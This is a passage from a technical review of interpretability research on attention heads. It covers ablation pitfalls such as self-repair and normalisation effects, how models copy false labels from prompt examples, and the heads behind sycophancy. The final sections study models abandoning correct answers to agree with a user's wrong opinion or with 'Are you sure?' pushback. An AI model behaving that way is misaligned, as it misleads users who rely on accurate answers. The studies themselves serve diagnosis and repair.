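Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

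McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, not single heads, on 1,209 factual prompts by replacing each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the original top answer. In one example, removing layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

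Removing a head can therefore have no effect for at least two reasons. In the example, C might write exactly (0, 3) whenever B is missing, or a later MLP might always subtract whatever B writes. Either way, B has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of zero. But if the MLP always cancels B, B never influenced the answer. The contributions of later components in the intact run show which reason applies.

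Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. In Pythia-1B, they replaced each head's output with its output from unrelated text, using a million tokens. They ran smaller or similar tests on other models, including Llama-7B. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they removed heads in the later layers, the components that followed compensated for many of them, but rarely completely. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

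Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor can convert a measured total effect into a direct one. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches that only need to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after partial repair. However, a search may misclassify borderline heads.

There is also evidence of compensation in newer models, though between layers rather than heads. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write in seven families of open models. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Removing a layer's contribution from the next layer's input could make the next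 layer write partly in the direction of the missing contribution instead. This effect was strongest in early layers.

GPT-2 did not show the pattern of opposition, so its circuits are a poor guide to how much compensation to expect in Llama or Qwen. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer's contribution creates states that never occur in normal use, and that the compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary opposition.

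### Redundancy without compensation

Removing a head can also seem to have no effect if the experimenter counts only changed answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that process images and text, using cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. The study identified heads that promote the learned answer and removed them together, then one at a time. Qwen-VL 7B had 21 such heads. In 85.5% of the cases where removing them all changed its answer, no single removal did. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

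Removing a single head still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but never enough to reverse it. Each head contributed only part of the lead, so the answer could survive a removal without another head compensating. These reductions are visible in the logit difference but not in accuracy.

If jointly ablating two heads has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, each may have been compensating when the other was removed alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used such pairwise tests to identify interchangeable heads in sycophancy. However, general damage to the model can also grow faster than the number of heads removed, so the experimenter should compare the result with the effect of removing random groups of the same size.

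### Heads that lower a token's score

Some heads mainly reduce the logits of particular tokens. In the indirect-object task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the correct name. Removing their contribution increases the logit difference, so an experimenter who looked only at this task could conclude that the heads cause errors and that deleting them improves the model.

Head 10.7 lowered the logit of a repeated "love" in an example from McDougall and colleagues, who call this behaviour copy suppression. They sampled web-text predictions from the 5% where the head helped most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

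The correct answer in the indirect-object task is always a name from earlier in the sentence, so a head that suppresses repeated words is always counted as making a mistake. In ordinary text, repeating a word is often wrong, and the same head reduces the model's overall error and its overconfidence.

A researcher can check the effect of an ablation by testing it on ordinary text and on prompts where the repeated word is wrong, as well as on the prompts that produce the failure. A head could still be useful on average but harmful on a particular set of prompts. McDougall and colleagues couldn't predict exactly when head 10.7 becomes active or how strongly, so the tests would have to include prompts from the intended use.

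#### Suppression as a form of self-repair

Heads that lower scores can also hide the importance of the heads they respond to. Suppose a later head subtracts 70% of whatever head A adds to the Helium logit. If A adds 2, the later head subtracts 1.4, leaving a net contribution of 0.6. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6 even though A's direct effect is 2. The 1.4 difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has replaced A's contribution.

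Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda found that when they removed one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensated varied between prompts, at least in the smaller model where they checked this.

In the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation for missing name movers to heads 10.7 and 11.10. When the name movers predict a name, these two heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Backup heads attend to the name less when the name movers predict it, but attend to it more and raise its logit once the name movers are removed.

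Two recent studies differ on how much each mechanism contributes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair comes from opposition that already exists in the intact model. In the indirect-object task, all seven heads that followed its predicted pattern were counterweights of this kind. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that backup played a large role when it zeroed GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve information from the prompt. With ten heads removed, components outside the copy-suppression group supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of compensation. With twenty or more removed, their share was at least twice that of weakened suppression.

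The results are compatible if both mechanisms operate and how much each contributes depends on the model and the number of heads removed. The change in head 10.6 is hard to explain as weakened opposition, because its contribution was already slightly positive before it tripled.

### Side effects of the replacement value

Part of the measured effect, or of the measured self-repair, can come from the ablation method itself. Removing a head can change the factor by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, from S to S′, and this rescales every remaining contribution to the logits. When nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda give the change in a token's logit as

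change = (S / S′ − 1) × original logit + (S / S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

For example, suppose a token has a logit of 10, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and S / S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Normalisation has produced 0.19 of self-repair, although no other head or MLP has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda found this effect even in last-layer heads of Pythia models, where the design leaves only the normalisation to respond. Across many layers and models, it offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. That number is approximate, partly because they limited the share for each token to between 0% and 100%. (Elsewhere in the paper, they describe 30% as the share of self-repair that normalisation explains, which is a different quantity.)

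How often removing a head shrinks the normalisation factor depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement was an output from other text, 99% when it was the average output and 100% when it was zero. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

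Freezing the normalisation factor removes this side effect, but later heads and MLPs can still react to activations outside the model's normal range. Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 Small suggested that such disruption can account for most of the effect of zeroing a typical component. In that case, ablation makes a head look more important than it is.

Experimenters can repeat the ablation with several replacement values and place more trust in effects that persist. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with the head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. This removed the information needed to choose between "Mary" and "John" but kept the information that a name should come next.

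Even when the methods agree, the model may have been outside its normal range. A head's average output can be a value that no prompt produces. In the earlier example with three reference prompts, B wrote either (0, 3) or (0, 0), but its average was (0, 1). An output taken from a real prompt is one the head does produce, but it may never occur together with the rest of the residual stream.

### A specific role or general damage

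A large effect does not show that a head has a specific role in the failure, even when the head's output is replaced with realistic values. For example, removing a head may make the model agree less with the user only because the head helps the model answer with a letter. Removing it would then harm every multiple-choice answer.

Many heads also have more than one function, so a label based on one task can be misleading on another. Induction heads usually find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Wang and colleagues found that in the indirect-object circuit, these heads' output instead marked the position of the repeated name. Rushing and Nanda note that the supposed backup name movers act as ordinary name movers in some other texts. Deleting them would therefore affect more than the cases where the main heads fail.

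Testing the model on other tasks, such as addition in Huang's audit of copying heads, can show whether removing a head damages only the proposed function. The best tasks resemble the failing one in every respect except that they don't require that function. For the helium question, they would include multiple-choice questions without an opinion and questions where the user gives the correct answer. Damage on these tasks can refute the claim that the head is specific to the proposed function, but a lack of damage rules out only the other functions that the tasks cover.

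### When the selection guarantees the result

Experimenters often choose heads by direct logit attribution and then ablate them to confirm that they matter, which can be circular. If they choose head B because it contributes −3 to Δ, zeroing B must raise Δ by 3 unless other components respond or the normalisation changes. The ablation therefore mostly repeats the attribution and gives no independent evidence that B carries the user's opinion.

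*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tests this objection. It looks for heads that find an answer by its meaning instead of copying a matching word. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a long text and write "Yuki", the name of the person the passage links to it. Each head's score is its contribution to the correct answer's logit from the relevant passage, minus its contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the passage's length.

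In the study, ablating a head meant replacing its query vector, which determines where it attends, with an average. Performance was measured with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on 800 questions not used to choose the heads. For Qwen3-8B, ablating the 50 top-ranked heads reduced the score from 0.401 to zero, while ablating randomly chosen heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

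If performance dropped only because ablation removed support for the answer, ablating heads that contribute just as much from irrelevant parts of the text should lower it equally. The study therefore ablated the lowest-ranked heads, whose contributions to the answer's logit were also large in absolute size. In all six models, performance stayed close to its level after ablating random heads. The study concludes that the source of a head's contribution matters, not only its size.

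This makes a purely circular result less likely, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, a head gets a very low score either if it supports the answer from outside the passage or if it reads the passage and lowers the answer's logit, as a copy-suppression head might. Removing the second kind of head would help the answer. Second, the ablation changes where a head attends but not how it transforms what it reads, so a head that draws on the text in general could keep contributing about as much as before.

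A more convincing comparison in the same study ranked heads by how much they attended to the relevant passage, ignoring their outputs. This ranking does not guarantee that removing the heads will lower the answer's logit, yet ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B still reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 heads chosen this way gave a ROUGE-L score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads chosen by their logit contributions.

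The study also tested whether ablating the selected heads caused general damage. Accuracy on arithmetic and well-known facts stayed near its original level, but in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MuSiQue, a test of answering questions from supplied documents, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. Ablating random heads changed MuSiQue accuracy by no more than 0.05. This supports the view that the selected heads help the model use information from the prompt. However, the arithmetic and factual questions were short, such as "What is 47 + 23?", so the results can't show whether ablation impaired retrieval or a more general ability to process long texts. A long prompt whose question requires no retrieval would be a better test.

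Activation patching and logit contribution gave mostly different lists of important heads. Their top 10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. The study therefore claims only that its selected heads matter as a group, not that each one matters by itself.

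## Copying false answers from examples in the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt usually improve a language model's answers, but the model often repeats any mistakes they contain. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, made an early attempt to trace this failure with both methods. They used the logit lens to find the layers where false examples begin to lower accuracy, then ablated attention heads to find which were responsible.

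Halawi and colleagues tested 11 open models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They used 14 datasets, covering tasks including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new text. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with what they call permuted labels, where the classes had swapped labels, so every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive".

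Models often favour one label regardless of the text, so the main measure was calibrated accuracy. With two classes, an answer counts as correct if the true label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset. If the median for "Positive" is 70%, a positive review counts as correct only when the model gives "Positive" a probability above 70%.

With 40 examples, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, by 28 points, and random labels lowered it by 15 points. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J's tendency to choose the label that the permutation called for roughly doubled as the number of false examples rose to 40, so it was following their pattern and not just choosing labels at random.

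### Accuracy layer by layer

Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to get an accuracy curve for each prompt. The curves for correct and permuted labels were similar in early layers but separated at a critical layer, after which accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They defined the critical layer as the point where the gap between the curves first reached half its final size, so part of the gap appears earlier.

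Overthinking is a decline in accuracy in a model's late layers, so named because stopping the model early would give better answers. With permuted labels, GPT-J's predictions after layer 16 were more accurate than its final ones on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's were more accurate after layer 19 on all 14. But the effect depends on the prompt format. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of 15 formats. Four did not show this pattern, and one performed poorly even with correct examples.

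### From late layers to five heads

To separate the roles of attention and MLPs, Halawi and colleagues zeroed one or both in all the late layers. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Full model | No late heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
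| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy by about as much as removing those layers entirely, while removing the MLPs hardly helped. The damage done by the late layers therefore depends mainly on attention. The effect was weaker in GPT2-XL, and removing late heads made no clear difference in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. The evidence that late heads cause the damage comes largely from GPT-J, which is also the model in which the study ablated individual heads.

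Halawi and colleagues proposed that *false induction heads* do with classes what ordinary induction heads do with repeated tokens. Such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples, favours examples of the same class as the new text, and promotes the labels it finds there. To score the first two properties, they used

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of classes − 1)

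Suppose a prompt has two examples from each of three classes. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of the two matching labels and 0.05 to each of the other four labels has a score of 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that gives 0.1 to each of the six labels has a score of zero.

This formula does not depend on whether a label is false. A head with a high score would probably copy the right label if the examples were correct, so "false" describes the labels it copies on these prompts rather than a distinct type of head.

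The scores came from a toy dataset in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. They were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer. Halawi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and checked the third property by projecting the heads' outputs through the unembedding matrix. On average, the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads. Because this check normalised each head's output separately, 6.5 is not the heads' actual contribution to the final logit difference, but the contrast with random heads is still clear.

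Zeroing the five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. None of the 14 datasets was used to choose the heads, so the heads' role extends well beyond the toy task.

Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy when the examples were false, and sometimes widened the gap. With random labels, removing the selected heads reduced the gap by 31%, while removing random heads widened it by 19%. The selected heads came mostly from later layers, so random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer control. Percentage changes are also unstable when the original gap is small. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, removing even random heads reduced the permuted-label gap by 23%.

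### What accounts for the remaining gap

More than 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components involved, or that zeroing the heads may have damaged the model by pushing its activations outside their normal range. They recommend repeating the test with the heads' outputs set to their average instead of zero.

Another reason removing the five selected heads doesn't close the gap is that much of it probably comes from earlier layers. In the paper's figures, GPT-J's full gap is 65.5 − 37.4 = 28.1 points. With every layer after 16 removed, the gap is still 64.0 − 47.7 = 16.3 points, or 58% of the total, so most of it is already readable at layer 16. Removing all the later heads cuts the gap by 40%, hardly more than the 38.9% for the five selected heads. This comparison is rough because 38.9% is an average of separate percentages for each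 dataset.

Even so, removing five heads may not be enough. On the toy dataset, performance kept improving as Halawi and colleagues removed 15, 35 and then 75 heads.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that a newer model, Qwen3-4B, spreads the work of copying labels from examples over many heads and more than one stage. They tested the 36-layer model on sentence classification with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. About ninety later heads, called readers, compare these classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the matching labels. The readers fit the description of false induction heads, but they depend on what the earlier heads write.

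Gao and Gao removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured the margin, which is the correct label's log-probability minus the other label's. No single reader was necessary, since removing any one lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Another 24 heads suppress the label that the model saw most recently, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats. If GPT-J has similar opposing groups, zeroing all its late heads would mix their effects.

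Examples may also affect the answer without copying. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that induction heads can promote only tokens already in the prompt, so they cannot explain how a model answers correctly when the correct label appears in none of the examples.

### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues first conjectured that the model computes the right answer internally but imitates the wrong one in the prompt. The logit lens curves fit this conjecture but support it less strongly than they appear to. With permuted labels, GPT-J's accuracy at layer 16 was 47.7%, compared with 64.0% at the same layer with correct examples. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the model got the same texts right in the middle layers and wrong at the end. Counting the texts for which this happened would test the conjecture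 more directly.

The study defends the lens by comparing it with probing, which trains a classifier to read information from the activations. A probe can succeed simply because the activations have many dimensions, even when the model does not use the information. The lens reads only the directions that the model itself decodes at its final layer. High lens accuracy therefore implies that a probe would also succeed, but the reverse does not hold.

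This is a good reason to take a successful lens reading more seriously than a successful probe, but it does not show that the model had settled on the answer. Calibration also makes the lens less strict, because it compares a label's probability across texts and not with other tokens. Accuracy can therefore be high even if neither label is near the top prediction. Without calibration, GPT-J's early-layer accuracy dropped to the baseline on some datasets, though stopping early still often beat the full model.

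In another test, Halawi and colleagues replaced the SST-2 labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy with false examples again declined in late layers, but stopping early no longer did better than chance. The earlier success at the middle layers therefore depended on the ordinary meaning of the label words. This is also evidence against the idea that the model treats permuted labels as arbitrary names for the classes.

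Gao and Gao measured the influence of meaning and examples separately. They used prompts with natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and the same prompts with those labels exchanged. Let R be the push from the examples and P the push from the words' meanings, with the margin measured in favour of the label that the examples support. Then

margin with natural labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

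In Qwen3-4B the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives an R of about 2.87 and a P of about 2.52. The two influences are nearly equal, so the model follows the exchanged labels only slightly more than the words' meanings. The exchanged-label margin rose with model size, from −0.03 nats in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 1.05 in the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger models followed false examples more. Instruction tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model made both influences about 2.5 times stronger without changing their balance much.

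Some heads suppress the influence of meaning. When Gao and Gao removed these heads one at a time and added up the increases in P, the total was 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 nats in the largest. Part of the override may therefore come from these heads, which a search for heads that copy labels would miss. The override seems better described as a competition between two influences than as the model reaching the correct answer and then replacing it.

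### When following the examples is the task

Whether copying a false answer is an error depends on what the user wants. The examples may contain mistakes, or the user may be deliberately using labels in an unusual way. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) treats flipped labels as deliberate and scores them as correct. All the models it tested learned the new mapping from the examples.

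Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a similar case in which the user wants the examples to override what the model knows. Their prompts contained sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, from which the model should infer that it must add one to each total. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B did this correctly 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model returned to ordinary addition in every case. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Disabling heads like the first six to protect a model from false examples could therefore also stop it from learning a rule the user intends.

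### False examples in other recent models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a more extreme case, in which all eight examples have the same wrong label. If the new text describes a dog, for instance, every example has the label "cat". Accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens showed the right answer ahead almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but never at layer 14.

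Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But accuracy was measured only on texts whose right answer is "dog", so a lens biased towards "dog" at those layers would also score 100%, whatever the text. Even in the control prompts, which had a balanced mix of labels, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the later layers. The high accuracy in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that the model had identified the animal. Halawi and colleagues' calibrated measure on balanced datasets protects against this bias.

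The interventions gave mixed support for the idea that the model copies the false answer from the prompt. In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from the control run restored 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". Zeroing the heads identified by direct logit attribution did not restore that probability and worsened performance on the control prompts. Patching can restore an answer that ablation cannot, as in Khemais's two-head example.

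Liu also labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which Liu takes as evidence against copying a single misleading label. But false induction heads can attend to several labels at once, so copying could also spread probability across the five words.

A model can copy a false example even when it has no prior knowledge to override. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used tasks that models can do only at chance level without examples, such as inferring which arithmetic operation a prompt uses. In four Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, making one example false lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, although most of the examples were still correct. When this changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the new answer followed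 the false example's operation 81% of the time.

Trained probes detected both the correct and the false operation in early-to-middle layers, but the logit lens did not show confidence in either until late layers. Jiao and colleagues then selected two groups of heads. Heads in the first group, mostly in early-to-middle layers, attend strongly to a particular example and change their output when that example is false. Heads in the second group, mostly in late layers, shift their direct contribution towards the false operation.

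Removing five to ten heads from either group usually improved accuracy with a false example, while removing random heads lowered it. The largest relative gain, 11%, came from removing eight heads in the first group from Llama-3.2-3B, but removing only five of them had no effect. No gain in Qwen3-4B exceeded 2%. The benefit of removing late heads carried over to some extent between tasks. Removing ten that Jiao and colleagues had selected on a made-up-vocabulary task improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by 3.8% on average. Removing the earlier heads helped even though most of them act before the lens shows confidence in either operation.

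## Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion

A model usually needs to see many false labels before it copies them, but a single sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)" can make it give a wrong answer. Sycophantic agreement is one of the easier failures to trace because experimenters can add this sentence to almost any question without changing the rest of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues did this in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They used MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and began each prompt with an opinion that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. Agreement ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across the seven models, with the average of 63.7% mentioned earlier.

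The user's claimed expertise made little difference to how often the models agreed. The paper reports that agreement varied by at most 4.4 points within any model when users described themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, although its own results for Pythia 6.9B range from 51.3% to 58.5%. Attributing the opinion to another expert instead of the user had a larger effect, reducing agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.8% to 35.3%.

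### A late shift in the lens

To see when the user's answer takes the lead, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and rescaled the logits of the four answer letters:

score of x = (z_x − lowest z) / (highest z − lowest z)

The top-ranked letter scores 1 and the bottom-ranked letter scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correct answer and the user's answer had similar scores for the first ten layers. The scores for prompts with and without an opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19, and by layer 19 the user's answer scored clearly higher than the correct answer when the prompt contained an opinion.

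The correct answer never established a strong lead in those runs. The user's opinion seems to prevent it from taking the lead at all. The word "overridden" in the paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, because the lens doesn't show the model settling on the right answer and then replacing it.

The depth of the shift is also not specific to sycophancy. On questions with no stated opinion, Aravindan and Kejriwal's lens readings of the same model usually changed most at layer 18. The lens probably shows where the model selects an answer letter, whatever causes the choice.

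Wang and colleagues also used KL divergence to compare the lens's full distributions for the two prompts. The divergence rose sharply only in the last layers. They interpret this rise as a second stage, in which the opinion changes the model's representations more deeply, but a single shift could produce both results. The rescaled score compares the four letters even when all of them are very improbable, whereas KL divergence weights each token by its probability and so stays near zero until the letters become likely.

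Their patching test does not locate the opinion either. They swapped activations between the two runs at the layer where they judged the divergence to be greatest, which was layer 32 in Llama. Inserting the plain activation reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But Llama has 32 layers, so only the final normalisation and unembedding remain after that point. Swapping the vector there swaps the finished answer. (Elsewhere the paper puts the peak at about layer 23, where a patch would have been more informative.)

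### The opinion acts before the answer is readable

Chen and colleagues instead patched every layer, using the helium question and others like it. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably answered correctly on its own, 32.8% got a different answer when the user stated at least one of the three possible wrong opinions. The experiments used only the questions whose answers changed.

Their logit lens results agree with those of Wang and colleagues. The probability of each of the four letters stayed near 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, it rose sharply for the correct answer in the run without the opinion and for the user's answer in the run with it.

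They then copied the residual stream at the last position from the plain run into the opinion run, one layer at a time, and let the later layers recompute. The measure was the share of the logit difference that the patch restored:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

For example, suppose Δ, the logit of (D) minus the logit of (B), is 2 in the plain run and −1 in the opinion run. A patch that raises Δ from −1 to 0.5 has a recovery of 1.5 / 3, or 50%.

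Recovery began to rise at about layer 12. A patch in an earlier layer has little effect because later heads can still copy the opinion from the user's sentence to the last position. A patch after those heads have run removes what they copied. The opinion therefore first arrived at layer 12 or earlier. If one head copied it at layer 8 and another copied it again at layer 13, patching at layer 8 would change nothing.

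In the label-swapped control, helium has the label (B) and the user states no opinion. Patching the plain vector into this run had almost no effect before layer 17, where recovery jumped, so the early signal isn't simply the answer. The lens and patching results therefore agree on when the model retrieves an answer, and the opinion affects the outcome about five layers earlier.

Chen and colleagues call the early step "opinion registration" and the later one "answer retrieval". The gap between the two steps is evidence that the lens can miss a cause. However, they used only the ordinary logit lens, and a tuned or Jacobian lens might have detected the opinion sooner and shown a smaller gap.

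### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

To find the heads responsible, Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with one head's output at a time. Many heads from layer 17 onwards affected both the opinion run and the label-swapped run, and their effect sizes in the two runs were strongly correlated (r = 0.85). Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these answer-retrieval heads, since they seem to help select the answer whether or not the user has stated an opinion.

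Some heads in layers 0 to 16, the opinion heads, also had large effects in the opinion run, but their effects there were only weakly correlated with those in the label-swapped run (r = 0.26). This low correlation is less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues drew the boundary at the last layer where patching the whole vector had almost no effect on the label-swapped run, so heads before it were unlikely to have large effects in that run. The large effects that some of these heads had when an opinion was present are stronger evidence.

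Chen and colleagues next trained classifiers to identify an answer from each head's output. In the opinion run, the opinion heads' outputs strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one, and in the plain run they strongly encoded neither. The retrieval heads' outputs encoded whichever answer the model was about to give.

The model agrees with the user in every opinion run in this sample, so these runs cannot show whether the opinion heads encode the user's answer or the model's own. Questions on which the model disagrees with the user would separate the two. If the heads still encoded the user's answer on those questions, something later in the model would have to determine whether it follows the opinion.

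### Removing the opinion heads

Chen and colleagues then zeroed the opinion heads one at a time and ranked them by the sum of the resulting accuracies with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. They next zeroed the heads cumulatively in that order. In Llama, zeroing a small set of heads eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without the opinion.

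Patching also reduced agreement. The table shows the effects of zeroing one head at a time and of patching several together. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and agreement starts at 100% because of how Chen and colleagues selected the questions.

| Model | Last layer before answer retrieval | Largest accuracy gain with the opinion, one head zeroed | Largest accuracy loss without the opinion, one head zeroed | Agreement after patching several heads |
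|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | 44 | 6 | 13.5% (4 heads) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 17 | 16.0 | 4.9 | 18.6% (10 heads) |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 27 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 23.0% (10 heads) |

The signal is more widely spread in Mistral and Gemma. Patching another ten heads in Gemma lowered agreement further, to 13.1%. Patching more heads in the other two models changed little.

The selection of questions also affects how to interpret the gains, because accuracy with the opinion starts at zero. Almost any disturbance can raise it, and random guessing would give 25%. The small loss on plain questions rules out guessing as the main explanation. But the model may have been close to switching answers on some of the selected questions, and removing unrelated heads could also switch some of those answers back. Chen and colleagues don't report an ablation of random heads from the same layers,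 which would show how often this happens.

They also do not describe any held-out questions for the ablation. The ranking favours heads whose removal lowers plain accuracy only a little, so the cumulative loss is probably somewhat larger on new questions. Despite these gaps, a gain of 44 points from removing a single head is large, and the patching results support the same conclusion with a different method.

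### What the opinion heads carry

If the opinion heads only detected the letter "(B)" in the prompt, they would be of little interest outside multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the head-level patching in Llama with three other kinds of prompt:

- Free-form trivia questions, where the user suggests a wrong answer by name.
- Conversations in which the model first answers correctly and the user then proposes a different option.
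- Multiple-choice questions where the user describes the wrong option without using any of its words. Instead of "hydrogen", for example, the user refers to "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

In each case, eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same as in the original test. The correlations across early heads were 0.85, 0.73 and 0.86 respectively.

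Simple copying is unlikely because the opinion and the answer share no words in the description test. In a separate check, none of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads met both of the usual criteria for an induction head, which distinguishes them from the heads that copy false labels from worked examples.

An opinion head could carry the answer in a form that the lens cannot read, or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user mentioned". A reference should lose most of its meaning in another prompt, so Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question, inserted it into an unrelated one, and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Opinion heads had about a fifth of the effect of answer-retrieval heads.

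They conclude that opinion heads mainly carry references, like the third number in the earlier example, which recorded a preference for (B) without specifying an element. The transfer test supports this but isn't decisive. Retrieval heads write in a form close to the output, while an opinion head's signal passes through many more layers, which could weaken it even if it contained the answer.

Instruction tuning amplifies the opinion heads but does not create them. Seven of the ten strongest early heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in the base model. The instruction-tuned model's top ten had an average recovery of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the top answer-retrieval heads, the averages were almost identical (0.118 and 0.117). This comparison used the statement "The answer is (B)" without attributing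 it to a user, so it may partly measure how readily each model accepts assertions in its prompt.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also push back without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the user reply to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of questions, Mistral's on 10.7% and Gemma's on 0.8%. Gemma had too few changed answers to analyse its heads.

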